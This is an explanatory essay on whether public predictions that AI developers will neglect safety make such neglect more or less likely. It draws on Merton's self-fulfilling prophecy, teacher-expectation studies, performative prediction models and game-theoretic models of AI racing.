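# Whether predicting misconduct by AI developers makes it more likely

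## What the claim says

Journalists, researchers, campaigners and former employees often predict in public that AI developers will neglect safety, usually as a warning. A less familiar worry is that a developer may become more likely to neglect safety when it, its rivals, its investors and its staff all hear these predictions. The predictions could also make neglect less likely, since warnings sometimes prompt people to prevent the predicted harm.

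*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) is a recent example. Axios published the article on 22 September 2026 under a web title that ended with the forecast that "AI safety may always take a backseat to market domination". Mills gave mostly financial reasons. Goldman Sachs estimated that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading developers, were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which put them under pressure to keep producing better models. The top companies were also proposing more independent oversight, but the critics in the article expected financial pressure to outweigh safety.

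Publishing a forecast that AI developers will neglect safety makes it more likely to come true only if someone whose choices affect the developers reads it and believes it more firmly than before. That person must then act differently, in a way that makes neglecting safety more attractive or easier for a developer. An article that only repeats what its readers already believe has no such effect. An article that does change minds may also lead some readers to try to prevent the neglect.

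### Merton's bank

The standard account of how a prediction can make itself true comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines the Last National Bank in 1932, a sound institution with plenty of liquid assets. One Wednesday, factory workers who are not normally paid until Saturday queue at the tellers' windows because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal weakens the bank a little, and the growing queue alarms depositors who had not believed the rumour. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

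Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which in turn "makes the originally false conception come true". He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. He also pointed out that people who spread a rumour that ruins a bank can afterwards cite its ruin as proof that they were right. The fact that such a prediction came true is therefore poor evidence that it was sound when it was made.

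In the opposite case, now usually called a self-defeating prediction, people respond to the forecast in a way that stops the event. Merton's essay mentions this only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". Suppose a journalist predicts that a company will release a model without the tests it promised, a regulator then asks to see the test results, and the company runs the tests. The journalist now looks like an alarmist. Scoring forecasters by how often they turn out right would penalise the journalist, whose warning worked, and reward the depositor who started the bank run.

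Merton thought that whether a prediction fulfils itself depends on institutions. He reported that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. Insured depositors have no reason to withdraw their money when they hear a rumour that their bank will fail. If the same holds for AI developers, the effect of a prediction of misconduct will depend less on its wording than on whether the rules leave anyone a reason to act on it.

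Real bank runs fit the parable less well than its fame suggests. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical studies and found clear evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. In the panic of 1893, the banks that suspended and later reopened had looked no weaker than the banks that stayed open throughout. But Biggs found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. The banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, already differed from the survivors before the runs began, so many of the depositors who ran may have been right about their bank.

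### Misconduct, baseline and reflexive effect

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. This works for a rumour that a bank is insolvent, because the bank either is or isn't insolvent when the rumour starts. The definition doesn't fit forecasts about AI companies well, because nobody knows today whether a company will break a promise next year, and saying that it probably will isn't true or false in the way that saying a bank is insolvent is. It is easier to work with probabilities, once the event they refer to is clear.

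Developer misconduct is a developer's knowing failure to keep its own safety commitments, or to take the care that its own view of the risk calls for. Honest mistakes don't count. Neither does a company's lack of caution if it sincerely thinks the danger is small, even if outsiders deplore it. A prediction of misconduct is a public statement that developers will, or probably will, commit it; a news report that a company broke a promise last year is not a prediction. The Axios title is a borderline case. It is hedged with "may" and names no particular breach, but it comes close because developers who call for oversight and a slower pace presumably think safety should not take a back seat.

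The baseline is the probability that the event would have had if nobody had published the prediction. The reflexive effect is the difference that publication makes:

reflexive effect = P(event, with publication) − P(event, without publication)

A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the misconduct more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the misconduct less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of some act of misconduct is 40% without publication and 45% with it. The reflexive effect is then five percentage points. If the prediction is published and the misconduct happens, the chance that publication made the difference is 5/45, or one in nine, assuming that publication never deters a company that would otherwise have offended. There is an eight in nine chance that the company would have done the same thing anyway, so a prediction can be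 self-fulfilling by this definition even when the misconduct would probably have happened without it.

Biggs deals with the problem of falsity similarly, by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. But he also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which British drivers follow because they know that other British drivers do. It would also exclude a developer that skips tests because it expects its competitors to skip theirs, and knows that this is why. That case surely belongs in the question of whether forecasts do harm, and the definition by probabilities includes it.

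The baseline also depends on whether the claim is about one article or all such predictions. A single article is compared with a world that still contains every other article of its kind, and its effect is likely to be tiny. All the predictions published over the years are compared with a world in which people talk about AI companies quite differently. Their combined effect could be much larger, but it is also far harder to estimate.

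### Three things that look alike

If someone predicts that a leading developer will release a model in 2027 without finishing the tests it promised, and one does, the forecaster may simply have read the company's incentives correctly. Its managers may have settled on the release date long before, paid no attention to the forecast, and would have done the same without it. Biggs calls this an inductively derived prophecy, meaning that the belief follows the facts and has no influence on them.

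The forecast may instead have caused the outcome, by convincing the company's board that no competitor would wait. The board then cut the testing short, which it would not have done without the forecast. This is self-fulfilment in the strict sense. From outside it looks the same as good forecasting, and the forecaster can claim vindication in either case.

Publication may also have changed only who committed the misconduct or when. Perhaps the company would have skipped the tests in November anyway, and the publicity brought the release forward to March. Or perhaps one company did in the spring what another would have done in the autumn. In both cases the reflexive effect on "some developer, during 2027" is zero, but the effect on "some developer, before June" is positive. In the second case, the effect is also positive for the company that offended and negative for the one that would otherwise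 have done so. A claim that a prediction caused misconduct therefore means little until it specifies who and by when. Timing can matter because a safety team may have needed those eight months to find a fault.

### What teachers' expectations show

Psychologists have spent decades separating accurate expectations from self-fulfilling ones in schools, where the data are good enough to tell them apart. The work began with a 1965 experiment described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968). Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified certain pupils as likely to spurt ahead intellectually. They had picked the pupils at random, so any later difference had to come from the label or from luck. After a year, the 65 labelled children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the 255 others 8.4. Nearly all of the advantage was among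 the youngest children. It was 15.4 points in the first grade, where only seven children were labelled, and 9.5 in the second. Grades three to six showed no significant advantage. A footnote reports that when Rosenthal and a colleague repeated the experiment in two Midwestern schools, the label made no difference to total IQ.

The study became famous and was then disputed. Five labelled children had scores that are hard to believe, such as a rise from 17 to 110, and Jussim noted in *Teacher Expectations* (2007) that the gap between the groups disappears without those five. About a third of the attempts to find the effect in classrooms, workplaces and laboratories succeeded. Critics called that unreliable, while defenders answered that chance alone would have produced successes about 5% of the time. A pooled analysis of 345 studies confirmed that the effect exists.

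The experimenters had planted false beliefs, whereas teachers normally form their expectations by watching children work, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is in ordinary life. Studies of ordinary classrooms measure what teachers expect early in the year and how pupils perform at the end of it, then adjust for earlier achievement and background. After those adjustments, when a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher, the pupil's achievement is only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. Jussim attributed two thirds to three quarters of the link between expectation and achievement to accuracy, and the rest to self-fulfilment. Jussim and Harber (2005) had similarly concluded in a review of the field, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, that expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves.

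These shares do not carry over to AI companies, because a newspaper has far less influence over a company than a teacher has over a six-year-old, and pupils, unlike companies, don't compete for a market. Planted expectations worked best early in the school year, before teachers knew the children, so a forecast may influence people most when they know little about the developer. Low expectations also harmed pupils less than high expectations helped them, and a prediction of misconduct is a low expectation. But the averages hide some large effects. In data from Michigan schools that Biggs cites, the gap between the lowest and highest expectation corresponded to a rise from a C to a B+ for African American pupils.

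The classroom research also found that teachers' expectations predict the grades they award better than they predict scores on standardised tests, most likely because teachers mark generously where they expect good work. Similarly, commentators who expect misconduct may interpret a company's ambiguous decision as fulfilling their prediction, even if the company acted as it would have anyway and perhaps did nothing wrong.

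### Who has to hear it

The worry about AI companies had appeared in print from inside the industry by 2019. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, used simple games between rivals in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to analyse how competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety. They assumed that companies care only about profit, to approximate a worst case. They then told readers that they did not find this assumption plausible, and that it was important to remember this because treating companies as profit-driven "can be self-fulfilling" and so can add to the problem. They offered no evidence for this claim, and as employees of a developer they had some interest in readers thinking well of developers' motives. But they could also see how such companies make decisions, and they applied the warning to their own paper.

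Their remark leaves open who is treating the company as a pure profit-seeker. A regulator with that view will act on it quite differently from an engineer who works there, and the two will also act differently on a prediction of misconduct.

Rival developers may take a forecast as evidence of what their competitors will do. If careful testing takes time, a company that expects the others to skip it has more to lose by being careful. Governments can respond with rules, which would tend to make the prediction less likely to come true, or they can conclude that restraint is hopeless. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, another Axios article from the same month, identified distrust as the critical barrier to oversight of the industry and noted that it extends to safety advocates from within the industry. A forecast of broken promises would deepen that distrust, whether or not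 it is deserved.

Customers and investors can reward a careful company only if they believe its care is real. A customer who believes every developer will put safety last has no reason to pay more for products from a company that promises otherwise, and an investor who believes speed wins may press for speed. Staff are closer to the decisions than anyone else outside the boardroom. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since accepted invitations to speak to current employees about his research, told Mills that the companies have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop. A bleak forecast might strengthen a conflicted employee's resistance, persuade them that resistance is pointless, or lead them to take another job.

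Predictions about AI companies and their products also reach AI systems, an audience Merton had no reason to consider. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of public text, including such predictions, and the systems may pick up patterns of behaviour from it.

These responses can have opposite effects, even when the same article prompts them all. If the article makes a company's investors impatient, the release may come sooner. If it also prompts a legislator to call the company's executives to a hearing, the release may come later and with more testing. The reflexive effect is the net result of both responses.

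## How publishing a forecast can change the outcome

Suppose a newspaper plans to publish f, its estimate of the probability that some leading developer will release a model next year without finishing the tests it promised. Executives, regulators and engineers may read the forecast and change their plans, so the actual probability after publication, R(f), may differ from f. The response function R gives the event's actual probability for each forecast the newspaper might publish. R is flat if nobody reacts, slopes upward if a higher forecast makes misconduct more likely, and slopes downward if a higher forecast leads people to prevent it.

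The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Revising the forecast to allow for the reaction doesn't obviously help, because people will react to the revised forecast too, and to every revision after that.

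In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that a published forecast can still be accurate despite this regress. They distinguished private predictions, which have no influence because nobody else hears them, from public predictions, and asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. This requires a fixed point, meaning a forecast f for which R(f) = f, where R(f) is the actual probability once f is published. They proved that at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump.

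The proof for a single probability can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the actual probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If R is continuous, it must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast will match the actual probability after it is published. Herbert Simon published the same argument in 1954 for election forecasts, which may lead voters to support the candidate who is ahead or the one who is behind.

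Both papers proved that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, pointed out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never find the right number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a richer model of an uncertain economy, a correct forecast may not even exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

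### An accurate forecast that raises the risk

Take an invented response function that slopes upward:

R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f

If readers were certain that no developer would skip its tests, the probability that one did would be 20%. Each ten percentage points they add to their estimate raises the actual probability by five points. Suppose they would estimate 20% without a forecast. The baseline risk is then R(0.2) = 0.3, or 30%, so they are underestimating it.

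If a forecaster privately calculates the risk as 0.3 and publishes that figure, the forecast will be wrong, because publishing it raises the risk to R(0.3) = 0.35. Publishing 0.35 instead would raise the risk to 0.375, and publishing 0.375 would raise it to 0.3875. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 is accurate, since R(0.4) = 0.4, but publishing it raises the risk by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4.

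Publishing a forecast of 0.7 raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.55. That forecast is 15 points too high, yet it increases the risk far more than the accurate forecast does. A reassuring forecast of 0.1 would lower the risk to 0.25. Only a forecast of 0.2 would have no effect, because readers already believe it, but it would be wrong because the risk would stay at 0.3.

These figures assume that readers fully believe the forecast. If readers moved only halfway from their initial belief of 0.2 to the published number, a forecast of 0.4 would leave them believing 0.3, and the actual probability would be 0.35. The accurate forecast would then be one third. This is why Palacio-Vera's forecaster must know how credible they are to readers.

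### Why a good record proves nothing about influence

Now suppose that warnings prompt people to prevent misconduct, so that the response function slopes downward:

R(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f

When the response function slopes downward, the same readers, who believe the risk is 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast, produce a baseline risk of 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 0.7 halves that risk to 0.25. Publishing 0.4 results in a risk of 0.4, as it did when the function sloped upward.

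| Published forecast | R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f | R(f) = 0.4, no reaction | R(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of misconduct in many similar cases, and misconduct occurs in 40% of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. This is true whether publishing them raised the risk by ten percentage points, lowered it by ten or had no effect, because the record includes only what happened after publication, not how often misconduct would have occurred without the forecasts.

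Nor can we tell from a forecaster's errors whether publishing the forecasts changed the outcome. A forecaster who says 0.7 and sees misconduct in 55% of cases looks somewhat alarmist, although with the upward-sloping response, publishing the forecasts caused almost half of that misconduct. A forecaster who says 0.7 and sees misconduct in 25% of cases looks worse still, even if publishing the forecasts halved the risk. Both records would be the same if forecasts had no effect and the misconduct rates were 55% and 25% anyway. Comparing the effects of different forecasts in otherwise similar cases could reveal the slope, but such cases are hard to find.

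Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who influences events can still pass checks far more demanding than an overall success rate. On every statistical test in a chosen set, the outcomes can look as though they were drawn from the forecasts. An observer could easily conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence.

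### Tipping points

A straight response function with a slope below one crosses the diagonal only once. An S-shaped one can cross it three times. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave an example in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money:

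R(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The example concerns a single prediction, but it extends easily to an industry in which people form expectations every year. Suppose the event is misconduct by AI developers, and each year everyone expects the risk to equal the actual risk of the year before. If the risk starts at 10%, it stays at 10%.

If a forecast raises the expectation to 50%, the actual risk is 47.6%. People expect 47.6% the next year, so the risk falls a little further, and it keeps falling in later years towards 10%. If the forecast raises the expectation to 70%, the actual risk is 71.8%, and it keeps rising in later years towards 90%, even if nobody repeats the forecast. The fixed points at 10% and 90% are stable, because the risk returns to them after a small disturbance, and the one at 60% is the tipping point between them.

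Tipping requires R to be steeper than the diagonal somewhere, so that one more percentage point of expected misconduct produces more than one point of actual misconduct. Readers must also believe the forecast enough for their expectations to pass the tipping point. If their expectations moved only halfway from 10% towards the forecast, even a forecast of certain misconduct would raise them only to 55%, and they would then fall back. A second such article a year later would raise them to about 77%, so repeated predictions might tip an industry that no single article could.

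Finally, R must stay the same while expectations are rising. If a government begins to inspect every release during that time, the upper fixed point may disappear, much as deposit insurance removed the reason to join a bank run like Merton's.

### Being right by changing the event

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a machine-learning paper, studies what happens when forecasters revise their predictions as new data arrive. It gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges more interest to borrowers who look risky, which makes them more likely to default.

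If θ stands for the settings of the bank's model, the distribution map D(θ) gives the statistical pattern of borrowers and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. For a single event, f plays the part of θ, and the distribution map reduces to the response function R. Let error(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data with pattern D. There are then two different standards for a good model:

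- θ is performatively stable if error(θ, D(θ)) ≤ error(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if error(θ, D(θ)) ≤ error(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

A stable model is the best one for the data that result from its own use, so the bank would see no reason to replace it, even if another model would have changed borrowers' behavior in a way that led to smaller errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers. An optimal model is the one with the smallest errors when each model's effect on borrowers' behavior is taken into account.

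The two standards differ even in the simple upward-sloping example. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if misconduct happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

R(f)(1 − f)² + (1 − R(f))f²

With R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f, the expected penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1f. The stable forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24. The optimal forecast is zero, with an expected penalty of 0.2, even though the probability of misconduct would then be 20%. The forecaster scores better by being wrong about the probability, because publishing zero makes misconduct less likely and the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, even with scoring rules that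 reward honesty when forecasts have no influence.

Steering reduces misconduct here, but it may not in other cases. In one of Perdomo's examples, the actual probability of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Publishing 0% therefore leads to a probability of 1%, and publishing 100% leads to 99%. These two forecasts tie for the lowest expected penalty. If the event were misconduct, a forecaster who cared only about the score would be indifferent between almost eliminating it and making it almost certain.

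### When revised forecasts settle down

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated revision converges. Suppose the bank refits its model each time to the data that resulted from the previous version. The process reaches a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The penalty's curvature is at least γ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. Each round shrinks the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

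For a single event and a squared penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of R must be between −1 and 1. Both straight-line examples satisfy it. Starting from 0.7, the upward-sloping response gives revised forecasts of 0.55 and 0.475, which approach 0.4 from above. The downward-sloping response gives 0.25, 0.475 and 0.3625, which approach 0.4 while alternating below and above it.

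Revising a forecast to account for people's reactions can fail to make it accurate if they react only above some threshold. Suppose a regulator inspects a developer if and only if the published probability of misconduct is above one half, that inspection always prevents misconduct, and that misconduct always happens without it. Any forecast above one half then leads to no misconduct, and any other forecast leads to certain misconduct, so no single probability is correct. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the same problem for epidemic forecasts and proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each possible policy. In the developer's case, the forecast would be that misconduct will happen without an inspection and won't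 happen with one, which is correct whatever the regulator decides.

Perdomo's 2025 paper gives another solution, which is to let the forecaster choose at random which of several numbers to publish. Forecasts that are right on average are then always possible, however R jumps, but they may be useless. In his one-point example, the forecaster switches between 50% and a number just above it, and receives close to the largest possible expected penalty.

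The convergence results apply better to a bank with thousands of loans than to a newspaper that writes about a handful of AI developers. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same distribution of outcomes whenever it is used. But a forecast that developers will skip tests may have different effects before and after an accident or a new law. There may then be no fixed response function, and successive forecasts may not converge.

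### Forecasting companies that watch each other

The bank's borrowers also respond to the bank without caring what other borrowers do, whereas AI developers care what their rivals do. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, studied forecasts in a setting where each participant's best choice depends on everyone else's. Members of a group choose whether to contribute, at some expense to themselves, to preventing a disaster. If enough of them contribute, everyone is safe, including those who didn't. If too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have. The expense is small enough to be worthwhile for a member whose contribution would decide whether the group succeeds, but not for anyone else.

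Suppose there are ten developers, and disaster is avoided if at least five of them are careful. A forecaster they all trust announces which ones will be careful. If the forecaster names exactly five, each of the five sees only four other careful developers and concludes that its own care is essential. The other five see that their care isn't needed, so everyone behaves as forecast. A forecast that nobody will be careful also comes true, because no developer can prevent the disaster alone. Both forecasts are accurate, but disaster is avoided only with the first.

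If a forecaster simply revises each forecast to match the last outcome, the process will probably end in failure. If the first forecast names seven careful developers, each of them sees six others on the list and decides that it isn't needed, so nobody is careful. The revised forecast is that nobody will be careful, and this stays true from then on. If the first forecast names four, each of the six other developers thinks it is the missing fifth and takes care, while the original four give up. The next forecast names those six, who each see five others on the list and stop being careful. In this example, every first forecast that names a definite list of developers leads to failure unless the list has exactly five names. Góis and colleagues proved that, in a fully connected group with complete trust in the forecaster, this process leads to low welfare with high probability over the initial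 forecasts.

The result is a reason not to assume that accurate forecasts are harmless, but the model is highly simplified. Real developers don't decide how careful to be solely based on whether they are the last one needed, and few of them believe everything journalists predict. Góis and colleagues also studied a version in which participants trust the forecaster less after inaccurate predictions, which limits how long a misleading forecast can influence them.

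### The unknown slope

This mathematics doesn't determine whether R slopes upward or downward for AI developers. If R is a straight line, the reflexive effect is its slope multiplied by the change in the risk readers expect. An article that raises the expected risk by two percentage points therefore raises the actual risk by one point if the slope is 0.5, and lowers it by one point if the slope is −0.5. A fixed point can exist with either slope, and a forecaster can have a perfect record with either.

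The slope depends on how people respond to what they expect of others. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who respond to a traffic forecast by avoiding the road they expect others to take are hermits. A developer that cuts its testing because it expects rivals to cut theirs is a tracker, and one that tests more carefully because it expects nobody else to is a hermit. Hermits lower the slope, as do regulators who act on a warning.

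Work on elections suggests that the same forecast can produce either response. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a visible forecast can help bring about the predicted result when donors, journalists and institutions adjust to the expected winner. It can also help prevent that result if the favourite's supporters stay at home or the trailing side mobilises. For a prediction of misconduct, the trailing side would be the regulators, staff and campaigners who want the tests done. They might mobilise when the forecast is 40% and give up when it is 90%, in which case R would slope downward over part of its range and upward over the rest.

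The overall slope could also be small because strong reactions in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Suppose rivals' reactions contributed 0.3 to the slope and regulators' reactions contributed −0.4, for a total of −0.1. An article that raised everyone's expectations by five points would then lower the risk by half a point. If regulators' reactions became half as strong, the slope would become 0.1, and the same article would raise the risk by half a point.

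## Expecting rivals to cut corners

Rival developers' reactions are the easiest part of the response function to model. A company that expects its competitors to skip their tests has more reason to skip its own, because it may lose customers to them while it is still testing.

Askell and colleagues described this as a game between two companies, each of which either develops its AI system responsibly or doesn't. For one of the companies, the outcome is worth:

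- a if both companies are safe
- b if it is safe and its rival is unsafe
- c if it is unsafe and its rival is safe
- d if both are unsafe

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimation, that its rival will act safely. Acting safely is the better choice if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

which can be rearranged as

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

The left side is the advantage of being safe when the rival is safe too, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is the cost of being the only safe company, weighted in the same way. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the company should act safely when

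p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold. Acting safely is the company's own best choice when the probability that a rival will act safely is at least this high.

Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely, and each corresponds to one letter in the inequality:

- High Trust: p is higher.
- Shared Upside: a is higher, so the companies gain more if both are safe.
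- Low Exposure: b is higher, so a company loses less by being the only safe one.
- Low Advantage: c is lower, so a company gains less by exploiting a safe rival.
- Shared Downside: d is lower, so the companies fare worse if both are unsafe.

Higher trust brings a company closer to its threshold, and the other four factors lower the threshold. (One footnote in the paper reverses the directions for b and c, apparently by mistake, since this contradicts the inequality in the previous footnote.) A prediction of misconduct may eventually change the payoffs too, for instance through customers, but its most direct effect is to lower p.

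### When a prediction changes the decision

With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or two thirds. A company that thinks its rival has a 75% chance of acting safely expects 7.5 from acting safely and 7 from acting unsafely, so it finishes its tests. If a widely read prediction lowers that estimate to 60% without changing anything else, the company expects 6 from acting safely and 6.4 from acting unsafely, so it skips the tests.

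A prediction changes this decision only if it moves trust across the threshold. The same loss of 15 points would not have changed the decision of a company that began at 95%, or of one that began at 50% and was already unsafe.

If c rises to 12, a company does better by exploiting a safe rival than by being safe too. Acting unsafely is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. Both companies would prefer mutual safety, worth 10 each, to mutual neglect, worth 4 each, but neither will choose to be safe. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Predicting that the rival will misbehave doesn't change the company's decision, because it would have acted unsafely anyway.

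If instead c is 6 and d is −2, the company does better by acting safely whatever its rival does. This could happen if customers punish careless companies heavily, or if an accident would ruin the company that caused it. A prediction again changes nothing, this time because the company would have acted safely anyway.

The effect reverses in one further case, where a company gains by exploiting a safe rival but suffers badly if both are careless (c = 12 and d = −2). The company should act safely only if p is below one half, so a prediction that lowers its trust from 60% to 40% makes it more careful, like the drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it. Askell and colleagues noted this exception, which they call an anti-coordination game.

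| c | d | Acting safely is better | Possible effect of expecting more misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | If p is above 2/3 | The company becomes unsafe |
| 12 | 4 | Never | None |
| 6 | −2 | Always | None |
| 12 | −2 | If p is below 1/2 | The company becomes safe |

(a = 10 and b = 0 throughout.)

So a prediction can be self-fulfilling through rivals' expectations only when the payoffs resemble those in the top row, where each company wants to be safe if the other is and unsafe if the other isn't. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes: both companies are safe, or both are unsafe. Which one occurs can depend on what each company expects, just as the survival of Merton's bank depends on what its depositors expect.

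In a Stag Hunt, a prediction can lead a company to cut corners even if the company doesn't believe it. Suppose both companies have the payoffs in the top row, and one of them thinks the newspaper article is wrong. If it also thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival took the article seriously enough to become unsafe, its own p is at most 60%, which is below the threshold, so it skips its tests as well. A depositor who knows the bank is sound may join the queue to withdraw money for the same reason. Askell and colleagues wrote that trust is prone to virtuous and vicious cycles, because if one company visibly loses trust in another, the other should trust it less in return.

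A company starts cutting corners only when its trust in its rivals falls below some threshold. Thresholds differ between companies, so each fall in trust leads a few more of them to cut corners. If many thresholds are close together, a small fall in trust may lead so many companies to cut corners that trust falls further and the rest of the industry follows.

Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build a reputation or retaliate. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that a game played once was more likely to make readers too pessimistic than too optimistic. They also acknowledged that safety is a matter of degree, and that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement. Being unable to tell probably gives predictions more influence, because a company that could inspect its rival's test results would have little use for a journalist's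 opinion of them.

### Which game developers are playing

Askell and colleagues called it an open question whether an AI race would be a collective action problem, and people have since argued for each of the main possibilities. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and in many of the models the players are countries. The decision is usually whether to race, a bigger decision than whether to finish a set of tests.

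*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes close to the view that a developer always does better by being unsafe. In standard investment theory, a company facing an irreversible decision with very uncertain returns should wait, and it should wait longer the more harm a mistake would do to it. The paper argues that this logic fails for AGI because a catastrophe would harm everyone, including those who had waited. The risk of catastrophe therefore cancels out when a competitor compares moving now with waiting, and the decision depends on the fear that somebody else will get there first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise began with the United States and China in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

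*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants many of the assumptions that advocates of racing make but still concludes that racing is generally in nobody's self-interest, because it greatly increases the risks even for the likely winner. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the behaviour of companies that say they are racing doesn't show that the race is worth winning, and that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If so, a developer that understood its own interests would be careful whatever it expected of others. A developer that misunderstood its interests might still react to a prediction that rivals will cut corners, since companies act on the payoffs they believe in.

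A middle position appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher. It answers people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement near superintelligence would be extremely unstable because each side would fear that the other was about to break it. Two sides decide whether to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing it to a safe rival is worth −W, and a loss of control costs everyone K. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its system. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. In the notation used above, with "safe" now meaning that a side doesn't build, the payoffs are:

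- a = 0
- b = −(1 − q)W − qK
- c = (1 − q)W − qK
- d = −qK

Building is always the better choice if c is greater than a, which is true when the risk, q, is below W/(W + K). Above that point the game is a Stag Hunt. The change comes at a risk of 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The risk has to reach 50% only if the two are equally large. That is roughly the level that Hunter Ash, another of the post's targets, thought deterrence required.

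These payoffs give a trust threshold of (1 − q)W/(qK), which is not in the post. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the risk at 12% should hold back only if it is at least 81% confident that the other side will. The threshold falls to 44% at a risk of 20%, and to 11% at a risk of 50%. Pessimistic predictions about rivals would therefore have the most influence on developers who think the danger is just large enough to be worth avoiding together. Developers who think the danger is smaller will race anyway, and those who think it is much larger need very little trust to hold back.

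Under the same payoffs, the claim that a shared catastrophe cancels out is correct for a developer who is certain that its rivals will race. If the rival builds, the term qK appears in both b and d, so it drops out of the comparison, and building is better by (1 − q)W however terrible the catastrophe would be. If the rival holds back, the catastrophe counts in full. Predictions that rivals will race make developers more certain that they will.

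One commenter on the post objected that the leaders who make these decisions may value winning far more than the author supposed, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A larger W raises the level of risk at which the Prisoner's Dilemma ends. The author also conceded that verification and assurance are the hard part of any agreement, even one that both sides would like to keep.

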